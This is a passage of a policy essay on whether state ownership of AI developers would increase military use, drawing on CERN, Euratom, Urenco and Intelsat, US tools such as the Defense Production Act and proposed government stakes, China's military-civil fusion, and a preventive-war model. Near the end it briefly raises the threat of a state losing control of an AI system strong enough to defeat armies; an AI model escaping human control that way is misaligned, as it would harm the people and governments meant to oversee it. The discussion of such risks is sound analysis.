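CERN has no inspectorate to enforce this. Its member states govern it through a council in which each has one vote. Its duty to publish makes a secret project difficult to run, and thousands of visiting scientists from many countries use its machines, so somebody would probably notice a weapons programme.

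Governments had little reason to start a weapons programme at CERN. CERN studies what matter is made of by colliding particles at very high energies, which is of little practical use to an army. Britain had already tested an atomic bomb in 1952, and France tested one in 1960. Both developed their weapons in national establishments while helping to pay for CERN.

The ban covers only CERN's own work, not what other people do with the results. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989, CERN put the software in the public domain four years later, and armies have used the web ever since. Supporters of a "CERN for AI" would have to decide whether they want the same openness for a model's weights.

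### What Euratom's ownership of uranium means

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg set up Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1958. Like the international body that the Acheson–Lilienthal report had proposed, Euratom owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian nuclear industries. But its treaty also gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use it, so a power company can burn Euratom's uranium in its own reactor and keep the income.

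Euratom therefore has legal title but few of the other rights that make up ownership. Its practical power comes from inspection. Users have to declare what they intend to do with their material, and Euratom's inspectors check the accounts and visit the plants to make sure it isn't used for anything else. The European Commission, which employs the inspectors, can punish violators and withdraw their material.

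The Euratom treaty does not ban military use. Euratom doesn't own material that a member is processing for defence or keeping at a military site, and its inspectors have no authority over it. France insisted on keeping its freedom to build a bomb, and tested one two years after Euratom began work. Inspectors can catch a company that secretly diverts civilian plutonium into a weapon, but they can't stop a member government from openly setting some aside for that purpose.

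### Urenco and the stolen centrifuge designs

Urenco came closer to owning technology that a country could use to make a bomb. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to jointly develop gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Operators can stop at the low concentration that power stations need or continue until the uranium is suitable for a weapon.

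The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German power companies own the rest. The treaty forbids the joint companies from producing weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, and the three governments promised not to help other countries acquire such weapons. A committee of the governments supervises Urenco, and inspectors from Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency check its uranium. No public evidence suggests that Urenco's plants have ever made material for a bomb.

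Urenco's centrifuge designs helped Pakistan build a nuclear bomb. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent 16 days at the Almelo plant, helping translate German centrifuge designs into Dutch. Dutch officials grew suspicious and had his employer move him to less sensitive work in October 1975. He left for Pakistan two months later with copies of designs and a list of suppliers.

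Pakistan enriched uranium with centrifuges based on those designs and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1983, a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly served with a summons.

Inspectors who counted uranium could not have caught Khan, because nothing was missing after he copied the designs. The partnership made the copying easier, since it had brought German secrets to a Dutch firm with weaker security. But a national project can leak too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb while the US Army guarded the laboratory.

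### Intelsat's voting rules

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, provides the best example of governments sharing a technology that also made money. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) tells its early history, and the same research group later proposed an "Intelsat for AGI". (Forethought defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant intellectual work.)

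In 1961 the US government wanted a quick success in space and influence in poorer countries, and it did not want the telephone company AT&T to monopolise satellite communications. The State Department favoured public ownership of the new satellite system, partly because it would look better abroad. The Pentagon preferred private ownership because it expected that to be faster. Congress compromised in 1962 by creating COMSAT, a private company with three of its 15 directors appointed by the president.

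The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to own the satellites, with COMSAT as manager. Members had votes in proportion to their expected use. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it.

The United States had a majority of the votes, but 14 types of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States also needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia could then provide all the extra votes, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

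The United States accepted less power over Intelsat later in return for a quick start. Intelsat covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the US share of votes at 40% and took management away from COMSAT over the next few years.

### Intelsat's military users

Intelsat's treaty, which opened for signature in 1971, limited military use only narrowly. Members could use the satellites for "specialized" services, such as broadcasting or navigation, only if these were not for military purposes. The treaty placed no such limit on ordinary public telecommunications, so an army could make telephone calls over Intelsat like any other customer. According to Forethought, the Pentagon had planned from the beginning to use the civilian network for everything except classified communications.

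The United States launched military satellites for secret traffic from 1966, so its armed forces lost very little from Intelsat's civilian status. That status also made the treaty easier to sign, since members did not have to put their most sensitive communications on a system shared with other countries.

Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001. Fibre-optic cables and other satellites had taken much of its business, and the end of the Cold War had removed the US government's political reason for supporting it. A small treaty organisation remained to protect worldwide access to the network, but it was not responsible for preventing military use. The new company set up a subsidiary, Intelsat General, which sold capacity to the US military, including links for drones. In 2012 Intelsat launched a satellite carrying communications equipment for the Australian Defence Force.

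Privatisation made these deals easier, but it doesn't fully explain them. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq greatly increased the American military's need for satellite capacity just as Intelsat became an ordinary company looking for customers. Had Intelsat remained a treaty organisation, it might also have found ways to carry much of that traffic, since it already allowed military users on its public services.

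### Did the rules keep the peaceful projects peaceful?

| Case | Owner | Military use the founding text allowed | Who enforced the limits | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1935–36 | Mostly private firms, with some state factories | Any use the government chose | Government, through contracts and export licences | Rearmament and war in 1939 |
| France, 1936 | State, with private minority shareholders in aircraft firms | Any use the government chose | Government ministries | Slow rearmament, then war in 1939 |
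| US atomic energy, 1946 | A civilian federal commission | Weapons, with defence as the "paramount objective" | President and Congress | 9 warheads in 1946, 18,638 in 1960 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A proposed international authority | None, once controls were working | The authority and the Security Council, without a veto | No agreement |
| CERN, 1954 | Member states | None | Council of members, helped by a duty to publish | No known weapons work |
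| Euratom, 1958 | The Community, for civilian material | Members' defence work, outside the Community's ownership | European inspectors | France built nuclear weapons separately |
| Urenco, 1970 | British and Dutch states, German companies | No weapons-grade uranium for bombs | Three governments and two inspectorates | No known bomb material, but Khan copied designs |
| Intelsat, 1964–2001 | Member states and their telecommunications bodies | Public services, but not specialised military services | The members | Military customers, with more after privatisation |

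CERN and Intelsat stayed largely civilian, but their rules on military use were never seriously tested. Their members' armed forces could get what they needed elsewhere. They would have had little use for CERN's research, and they could use Intelsat's public services. Nobody knows whether CERN's ban on military work would have survived if its machines had turned out to be useful for making weapons.

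Urenco is better evidence that rules can work, because its centrifuges could make bomb material. But it has had a purpose clause, two sets of inspectors and three countries watching one another since its early years, so we can't tell which of these safeguards mattered most. Its owners also had little need to cheat, because Britain had other sources of material for its bombs, and West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed not to build any.

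Frontier AI lacks some features that helped these projects. It has obvious military value, unlike CERN's particle collisions. Inspectors at Urenco can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything, as Khan did with the centrifuge designs. Intelsat's members could send secret military traffic over separate satellites, whereas an army may want the same frontier model that a bank uses.

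That overlap would also make it hard to apply the Acheson–Lilienthal plan to AI. The plan relied on separating dangerous activities, which the international authority would run, from safer ones, which countries could run themselves. The same AI model can format a memo or suggest a target. The French government faced a milder version of this problem in 1936, because French aircraft makers served both airlines and the air force. It took over most of the airframe industry and used it to build bombers and fighters.

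## Would state ownership of AI companies increase military use?

State ownership could increase military use of AI if it gave a government something it can't already get as a customer or regulator. The US government owns no frontier developer, yet its armed forces use several developers' models, and it can influence what developers build and sell. Its existing powers work well for buying AI or blocking its release but less well for making an unwilling company produce a particular system, so ownership would probably add most in that case.

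### What the government can do without owning anything

The Pentagon writes its own procurement terms, such as the "any lawful use" clause of January 2026, and a supplier that rejects them loses the sale, as Anthropic did. This gives the Pentagon a lot of influence when it can choose among several suppliers.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president compel companies to sell. If an agency labels an order as necessary for national defence, the company has to accept it and fill it before other customers' orders. In January 2001, Presidents Bill Clinton and George W. Bush used the Act to make gas companies keep supplying a Californian utility that the companies feared would not pay. But the companies only had to deliver the gas they normally sold.

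It is less clear that the government could order Claude without its limits. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that an unrestricted Claude was a different product. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic but never did, so the courts have not settled the question. Congress also has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) published a draft amendment to the defence bill that would reorganise the Act but keep "priorities and allocations" as its first part.

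The government usually cannot classify a private AI company's own commercial research. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. Separate laws cover nuclear weapons and some patent applications. If the government bought OpenAI, it would own the company's research and could classify any of it that affected national security.

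The government can also review models before their release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a federal institute test major new models early. The agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no right to block a release.

In June 2026, the government's national security concerns led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and another strong model until 1 July. The government did not need a shareholding to bring this about. The episode is evidence that the state can stop a company from supplying AI, but not that it can make the company supply AI to an army.

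### Control that grows without title

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, researchers at the think tank Convergence Analysis, used the term "soft nationalisation" for a process in which the government gains more and more control over AI companies that remain private.

Cheng and Katzke reasoned that American companies lead in AI, that advanced AI will affect national security, and that the US government is determined to keep its military and technological lead. They therefore expected officials to take more control of the companies as the models improved, using whichever combination of measures met their security needs and was legally and politically feasible. They listed 13 groups of possible measures, including oversight of daily operations, vetting of staff and customers, limits on computing power and purchases of shares. They thought full nationalisation was possible but unlikely, partly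 because some frontier laboratories belong to companies worth trillions of dollars.

These obstacles might matter much less in an emergency. If officials thought a rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI, Congress would probably find the money and pass the necessary laws. But even then, officials might not want to own the companies. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of the American railways for the war. Shareholders kept their shares, and the government paid them for the use of the railways and handed back control in 1920.

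A government can influence who runs a company, one of the main powers of a large shareholder, without owning shares in it. Nvidia is a recent example. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November 2026. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after senior US officials assured it that his return posed no national security risk, according to UA.News' *Trump considers US government acquisition of stake in chipmaker Nvidia*.

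Private ownership still protects a company. Anthropic was able to sue the government and win part of its case in California. A government laboratory that disagreed with the president would have no comparable right to sue.

### A small share without votes

In June 2026 President Trump said that giving Americans a stake in the big AI companies would be "a beautiful thing" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been promoting the idea to the administration for about a year, and people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. The Miami Herald described a proposal for AI companies to donate shares to a fund, but it was unclear how the government would acquire the shares.

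In early July the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested each leading developer give the US government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion at the company's November valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In an interview with TIME on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the frontier laboratories but said "I might" when asked about taking shares in them instead.

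The obvious precedent is Intel, where the US government converted $8.9 billion of promised funding into a passive 9.9% stake. A similar stake in OpenAI would give the Pentagon no right to order a new system or change OpenAI's rules. It would also give the Treasury little reason to buy AI for the military. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI and the Pentagon paid the company $200 million, all of it profit, the government's share would be $10 million and its net cost would be $190 million.

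A small stake could have more effect on civilian policy. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a financial incentive to help the company grow. Officials might then hesitate to suspend a profitable model, as they did with Fable 5, or to stop sales to a foreign army.

In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at the free-market Cato Institute, compared the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams, because it could favour companies it partly owns over their competitors. If it owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, for example, the Pentagon might face pressure to choose OpenAI. That could change which model the military uses without changing how much AI it uses.

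Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, opposed government stakes in major AI companies. When an interviewer asked him about them on 16 September, he said "I hope not" and "we don't want government to get in the middle" (BOL News). Michael had more reason than most officials to want power over AI suppliers, because he had spent months fighting Anthropic over its limits. His answer suggests he thought the Pentagon could get what it needed as a customer, although he also objected more generally to government involvement in successful companies.

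### The Senate bill and the Nvidia stake

The Senate's annual defence bill, filed on 16 June 2026, would let the Pentagon buy shares, but not in AI companies. It would create an equity account for the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which currently offers mainly loans, loan guarantees and technical assistance. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $250 million for the account in the 2027 financial year and restrict its use to critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

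Defense One (2026) adds that the Pentagon could provide no more than 40% of the total equity investment in a company, up to $500 million. The bill would also stop the Pentagon from buying shares with a separate fund meant to strengthen the defence industry. So the senators wanted to limit the Pentagon's shareholdings as well as permit them. Even if the Pentagon could invest in any sector, $500 million would buy only 0.04% of OpenAI.

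Since October, attention has moved from AI developers to Nvidia, their main chip supplier. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, reported on 2 December that senior White House officials wanted people to take Trump's remarks about a stake in Nvidia seriously. Trump had said in November that he would have "loved" to take one but was worried about legal problems, including insider trading. According to UA.News, he had not yet discussed a stake with the company. By early December, the government had announced no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or any other frontier developer.

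A stake in Nvidia would give the government a financial interest in chip sales to nearly every developer. It would do little to improve the military's access to chips, because the Defense Production Act already lets the government require companies to fill defence orders first.

Recently unsealed court papers also indicate how the Intel deal came about. According to material prepared for Intel's board and quoted by Primack, a government lawyer warned Intel's finance chief not to think "that this is a negotiation". The finance chief also heard that rejecting the deal would "have consequences". If this account is accurate, the government had considerable power over Intel before it owned any shares, and it got the shares because of that power.

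### Bernie Sanders's half of every AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a much larger public stake. On 18 June 2026, he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which would impose what he calls a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury. The bill would also tax shares issued later, including those for employees, to keep the public stake from shrinking.

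The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI models, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses. SpaceX would have to separate Grok from its rockets, so Grok's owners would no longer profit directly from military launches. But the bill defines advanced robotics by its "commercial or industrial" applications, so a company that makes only military drones might escape the tax. The companies with the strongest interest in military spending could then stay wholly private.

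Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists provided by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. One commissioner would represent public safety or national security. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with a company's financial interests.

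The bill does not mention military use. A commissioner could plausibly argue either that public safety requires keeping AI out of weapons or that it requires giving the army the best AI available.

With exactly 50% of the votes, the commission could usually block a proposal but could not pass one alone. If it also held half the seats on a company's board, a disagreement about military work would probably leave the existing policy in place, so OpenAI would keep supplying the Pentagon and Anthropic would keep its limits. The rule's effect at Anthropic is harder to predict because a trust there can choose most of the directors with a single share.

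Anthropic's refusal was ineffective because its competitors could accept the same work. State ownership could in principle address this, since the commission would own half of OpenAI, Anthropic and their main competitors and could try to stop all of them from accepting a military contract. However, the bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in a way that coordinates competition between companies in the same market. A policy of refusing a type of military work at every company might break that rule.

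The public would also gain a financial interest in the companies' sales. *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of the bill, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. It is also nearly 7% of recent federal revenue, so McDonald's argument about governments with non-tax income might apply. But the bill reserves the money for direct payments and services such as health care, so a president could not simply spend it on a war.

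Roll Call (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. The bill expires with the old Congress, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it. Some progressives are already planning how to use the government's existing stakes for their own goals, with the 2028 election in mind (Mueller, 2026, *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*). If one president acquires shares to make money, the next could use them to restrict or increase military sales.

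### Golden shares, laboratories and full nationalisation

A golden share can't make an unwilling company start working for the military, but it could make a company continue if the company needed the government's consent to add new restrictions to its terms of use. For example, a golden share in Google before 2018 could have required the company to get government approval before promising not to design AI for weapons. The government would have to write this power into the share, since a veto over moving the company's headquarters wouldn't cover such restrictions.

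Majority ownership would let the government replace directors who refused military work, and the new directors could appoint managers who would accept it. This is a much stronger power than the Defense Production Act gives the government, because it could decide what the company sold instead of having to prove that the company normally sold an unrestricted model.

Instead of taking over private companies, the government could build its own laboratory. It would own its models' weights and could give the armed forces a copy without negotiating with anyone. It would still need skilled researchers and a very large supply of chips, and its models might be worse than the private ones. If so, the armed forces would probably keep buying from OpenAI or Google, and the new laboratory would change little except the armed forces' bargaining position.

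Full nationalisation would remove the private owners. President Harry Truman tried to seize America's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners fairly. At its November valuation, OpenAI alone would cost more than the $1.15 trillion that the Senate's defence bill would authorise for a year.

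Even state ownership would not guarantee government control of the technology, because employees can resign. If the government nationalised only one company, many of its researchers might move to the others. If it nationalised all of them, the army would no longer have to find a willing supplier, but the government might end the competition that had produced good models.

### Why some people want a public owner

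Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist unrelated to the senator's bill, have argued since 2023 for "public AI". They want government agencies to build AI models as an alternative to those of private companies, not a state monopoly. They think a public model would be more accountable because elected politicians would oversee it, and that its developers would not have to put profit first.

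Accountability to voters could limit military use if voters wanted limits and knew how the armed forces were using AI. Many would object to AI that selects targets without human approval, but they might also support more military use, especially if they were frightened of China. Accountability is therefore a stronger reason to let voters decide than to expect them to decide against military use.

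Unlike a private company, a public laboratory would not need to sell anything to the Pentagon. But it would still need money from Congress, which is usually generous to defence. About half of federal research and development spending goes there. The head of a public AI laboratory could therefore have reason to describe its work as useful to the armed forces, just as the Air Force had reason to exaggerate the Soviet missile threat.

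Public AI can also have a military purpose. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt University, 2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argued that the United States should build public AI partly to protect itself. They worried that a government dependent on a few private suppliers would face high prices and conflicts of interest, and would lack expertise of its own. Their proposal might improve the government's judgement about military AI, but it would also make the government better able to use it.

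Supporters of public AI therefore disagree about its purpose, or at least emphasise different things. People who want public AI in order to reduce military use may be voting alongside others who don't share that aim.

### When the customer is also the owner

When a private company sells to the Pentagon, both have to agree to the contract. If the government owned the company, government officials would be on both sides. They could still disagree, as civilian and military agencies often do, but the president could settle the dispute.

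Under state ownership, the government would lose an outside critic. Anthropic publicly stated its objections, and a court ruled that officials had illegally punished it for doing so. A federal agency has no right of free speech against the government it belongs to, and federal employees are not allowed to strike. The company's employees could resign or complain to Congress, but they would have less protection than Google's employees had in 2018.

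This loss may be small, since Anthropic's refusal is not known to have prevented any military operation. It would matter more if one laboratory had a much better model than the others.

Secrecy would probably increase too, because of classification rules. A listed company has to warn investors about serious risks, whereas a government laboratory could keep its models and customers secret if officials thought disclosure would help an enemy. Congress would still oversee the laboratory, but often in closed sessions. Some secrecy is reasonable, since nobody should publish a working cyber weapon, but secrecy also makes it harder to check whether anyone is keeping to a limit on military use.

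State ownership could also drive away foreign customers. A German company might hesitate to put its trade secrets into a model owned by the US government. But private ownership does little to prevent such distrust. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, says its employees own it, but the US government has restricted the company because it fears the Chinese state's influence. American AI companies could lose foreign trust in the same way if soft nationalisation goes far enough.

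Losing those customers would make a company more dependent on the military, though perhaps not by much. If a company earned 2% of its revenue from military work and then lost civilian customers who provided half its revenue, the military share would rise to 4%. The company would have more reason to please the Pentagon, but it would still earn nearly all its money elsewhere.

### How China gets military AI from private companies

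Armed forces can get AI without state ownership of the companies that make it. China's armed forces can use the country's leading models, even though DeepSeek is a private company that grew out of a hedge fund, and ByteDance and Alibaba have private shareholders. The Chinese government gets a great deal from such companies without taking them over.

China draws private companies into military work partly through military-civil fusion, a policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research, companies and infrastructure. President Xi Jinping made it a national strategy, and in 2017 he became head of a new commission to direct it. Local governments and the armed forces encourage private companies to compete for defence work, but smaller companies can still struggle to get security clearances or to win contracts against well-connected state firms.

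The Chinese state also buys small stakes in companies. In 2021 a company backed by government bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. Such stakes seem intended mainly to influence what people can read and watch, rather than to supply the army, but they show that a government may need to own very little of a company to have a representative on its board.

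Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military for 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. However, the leading winners were state defence companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties. The study supports the claim that an army can use many private suppliers, but not that state ownership is irrelevant.

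We also can't learn from the contracts how many Chinese companies wanted to refuse. A private company in China has little to gain from a public argument with the army, so an enthusiastic company and a frightened one would look much the same to an outsider. China differs from the United States here because of its courts, press and one-party government, so an American government with the same shares in the same kinds of companies might have much less control over them.

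An army can sometimes use a company's AI without the owner's cooperation, so the state doesn't need to own the company. In 2025 Norinco, a state-owned Chinese arms maker, presented a military vehicle that used AI from DeepSeek, a private Chinese company. DeepSeek had published its weights, so Norinco could have used them without asking. Chinese military researchers had earlier adapted a version of Llama, a model published by Meta, a private American company, even though Meta's terms prohibited military use.

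### Switzerland's public model

A public owner of AI can also have a mainly civilian purpose, as in Switzerland. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, worked with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre to release a language model called Apertus. They published its weights and training methods, and intended it for research, education and business.

Public ownership of Apertus did not create a barrier to military use, though no one has reported that the universities built it to meet an army's needs. Anyone can download the model, and its Apache 2.0 licence does not ban military use. The Swiss defence procurement agency also runs a Cyber-Defence Campus with offices at both universities. A civilian public university can cooperate with its country's armed forces, as many American universities do.

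Apertus is also a poor guide to what would happen with a frontier model, because it is much less capable. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Apertus was trained with fewer than the 10²⁵ operations at which a model would count as an AI service under Bernie Sanders's bill. An army that can buy much stronger models has little reason to pressure the Swiss universities that built it. CERN had a similar advantage, since its members' armies did not need its particle collisions. We don't know whether the universities would keep Apertus mainly civilian if it became the best model for planning cyber attacks.

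State-owned laboratories elsewhere have different purposes. Abu Dhabi's government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which developed the Falcon language models and also has a centre for directed energy, a field that includes laser weapons. Apertus and Falcon are both state-owned, but we can infer very little from that about how close each developer is to military research.

### Does the agency in charge matter more?

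The US government owns both Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, and the National Institutes of Health, which study disease. Since they have the same owner, ownership cannot explain why they do very different amounts of military work. They differ because Congress gave them different missions, budgets and supervisors.

But the comparison exaggerates how much difference the agency in charge makes. Congress gave nuclear weapons to a weapons laboratory because they were weapons, and Los Alamos would still design them if it were moved to the health department. The Atomic Energy Commission was a civilian agency, yet it produced thousands of bombs under a law that made defence its main objective.

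NASA, the American space agency, is a better comparison because rockets, like AI, have both civilian and military uses. The 1958 law that created NASA gave it civilian space activities and left weapons and military operations to the Defense Department. This kept NASA mostly civilian, although its space shuttle flew several secret missions for the Defense Department starting in 1985. The armed forces also had their own rockets and satellites, so NASA did not have to meet all their needs.

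A civilian AI agency would find it harder to keep its model out of military use if the armed forces had no equally good model of their own. The Pentagon could ask to use the agency's model, and American law generally allows one agency to buy services from another. The agency's director might refuse, but the president could replace the director with someone more cooperative. An independent commission would offer more protection, though perhaps less than its supporters hope. Under Sanders's bill, the president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of other commissions who had similar protections while their lawsuits continued.

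The choice of agency would therefore matter most for routine work that never reaches the president. A health or science agency would probably spend more of its computing power on medicine than the Pentagon would, and hire people who wanted to do that work. Its staff would also notice if military projects began to take up most of their time. In a crisis, though, a president who controlled both the civilian agency and the army could change those priorities quickly unless Congress had prohibited particular uses.

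Congress could regulate the military's use of AI without public ownership of AI companies. For example, it could ban the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons without human approval, whether the model came from a federal laboratory or from OpenAI. It could also require the Pentagon to report how it uses AI for targeting. Because these rules would bind the Pentagon directly, they would still apply if the government bought an AI company.

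## Would a rival attack a government AI project sooner than a private one?

A law limiting the Pentagon's use of AI would do little to reassure a foreign government, because Congress could repeal it. A rival has to plan for what the United States might do with much stronger AI in a few years. If it expects to be far weaker by then, it may decide to start a preventive war now.

State ownership could increase the danger of a rival attacking, mainly if the government gathered the country's best researchers and chips into one secret project. There is much less reason to think that private ownership alone would reassure a rival.

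### When attacking beats waiting

Suppose states A and B disagree over a province, as in the earlier example of Fearon's model, but now care about two periods. The province is worth 1 today and F in the future. A's chance of winning a war is p1 today and will rise to p2 once its AI improves. A war reduces B's payoff by c whenever it happens, and the winner keeps the province for good.

If B attacks today, it wins with probability 1 − p1, so it expects to get

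(1 − p1)(1 + F) − c.

A would rather buy B off, but the most it can hand over today is the whole province, worth 1. In the future A will be stronger and will offer B only what B could get by fighting then, which is F(1 − p2) − c. A may promise to be more generous, but B can't hold it to the promise. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + F(1 − p2) − c.

B attacks if the first amount is larger. The cost c appears in both and cancels, which leaves

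F(p2 − p1) > p1.

The left side is what B loses by letting A grow stronger. The right side is the most A can compensate B, by giving it the whole province today instead of the share B could expect to win.

If F = 3, p1 = 0.5 and p2 = 0.9, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.5, so B attacks. If A's companies sell their AI so widely that p2 reaches only 0.6, the left side falls to 0.3 and B waits. With these values of F and p1, B attacks only if p2 is above about 0.67. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how much AI will change any country's chance of winning a war.

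The rule assumes that B knows both probabilities and that A has nothing to offer today except the province. It also assumes that B would still be willing to fight later, so A would have to leave it something. If war is so costly that B would later give up the province without a fight, the costs no longer cancel. In the example with p2 = 0.9, B would then get 1 by waiting and 2 − c by attacking. It would attack only if the war cost it less than 1, the province's entire value today, and a nuclear war would cost far more.

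### What ownership could change

Ownership could affect how suddenly A gains its advantage. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal steps instead of one, F stays at 3, and A can make a new offer at each step. The left side of the rule is then 0.3 at each step, while the right side is at least 0.5, so B never attacks. A government that pooled its companies' chips might produce a sudden jump, though its paperwork might also slow development.

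Private companies usually want to sell to as many people as possible, whereas a government might keep its best model for its own agencies. Wider access could narrow the military gap, but only if the rival has access too. The leading American developers have few customers in China, and their sales in countries such as Germany or Japan do little to reassure Beijing. Chinese developers' own models probably do more to keep p2 low.

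Secrecy matters because B may not know how strong A will become. If B thinks p2 will be either 0.9 or 0.6, it attacks once it believes the chance of 0.9 is above about 22%. A secret project that is probably harmless can therefore still provoke a war. A government laboratory would probably be more secretive than a company, since foreigners can at least test the models a company releases. But a company may not have released its strongest model.

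In the 2025 collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Sarah Kreps argued that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. She thought a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thought speed was dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Private competition may therefore make AI progress both easier for rivals to see and more frightening.

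A government can make promises about its own laboratory, though it can also break them. It has more trouble making promises about private companies it doesn't fully control, and a company can't promise that its government will never take it over. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the same collection, warned the country leading the race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. He noted that American companies have strong incentives to exaggerate it to attract investment. Their claims may also persuade foreign military leaders that p2 will be 0.9.

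### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, replied that the usual reasons for entering such a race are also reasons to avoid it. They discussed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The part of their argument about war has four steps:

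1. The first state to build ASI gains a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, ASI has to bring a very sudden leap in military power and stop other countries from credibly threatening nuclear retaliation.
2. Governments act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what ASI would do.
3. A rival will therefore see an American ASI project as a threat to its survival.
4. If the rival can steal the project's research, it will keep up and the United States will gain no decisive lead. If it can't, it has a reason to attack before the project is finished.

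Katzke and Futerman argued that anyone who wants a race has to assume the first two steps, because a race requires a decisive advantage to win and informed rivals to compete against. They didn't claim that the two steps are true.

The paper considers three ways the United States might avoid the risk of war. The rival might not understand ASI, but then there would be no need to race. The United States might hide its progress, but a rival could watch its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or the rival might think it could still win the race and so choose not to attack. In that case the race would be very close, and neither side would have time for safety.

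A fourth possibility is that the rival understands the danger but expects an attack to fail or to bring terrible retaliation. Katzke and Futerman accepted that full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the rival as an American victory in the race. They thought the rival might still risk a limited attack, using cyber weapons or conventional missiles, in the hope of keeping the war small. That is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on which attacks the rival thinks it can make without starting a larger war, as well as on what it fears from ASI.

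Even a country that avoided war might lose control of an AI system strong enough to defeat armies, and whoever did control the system could seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore concluded that both countries would prefer mutual restraint to a race. They called this a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races.

In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, but this would contradict their argument.) With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. Imperfect inspections could therefore be enough to make restraint worthwhile, although the payoffs are invented and others would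 give a different threshold.

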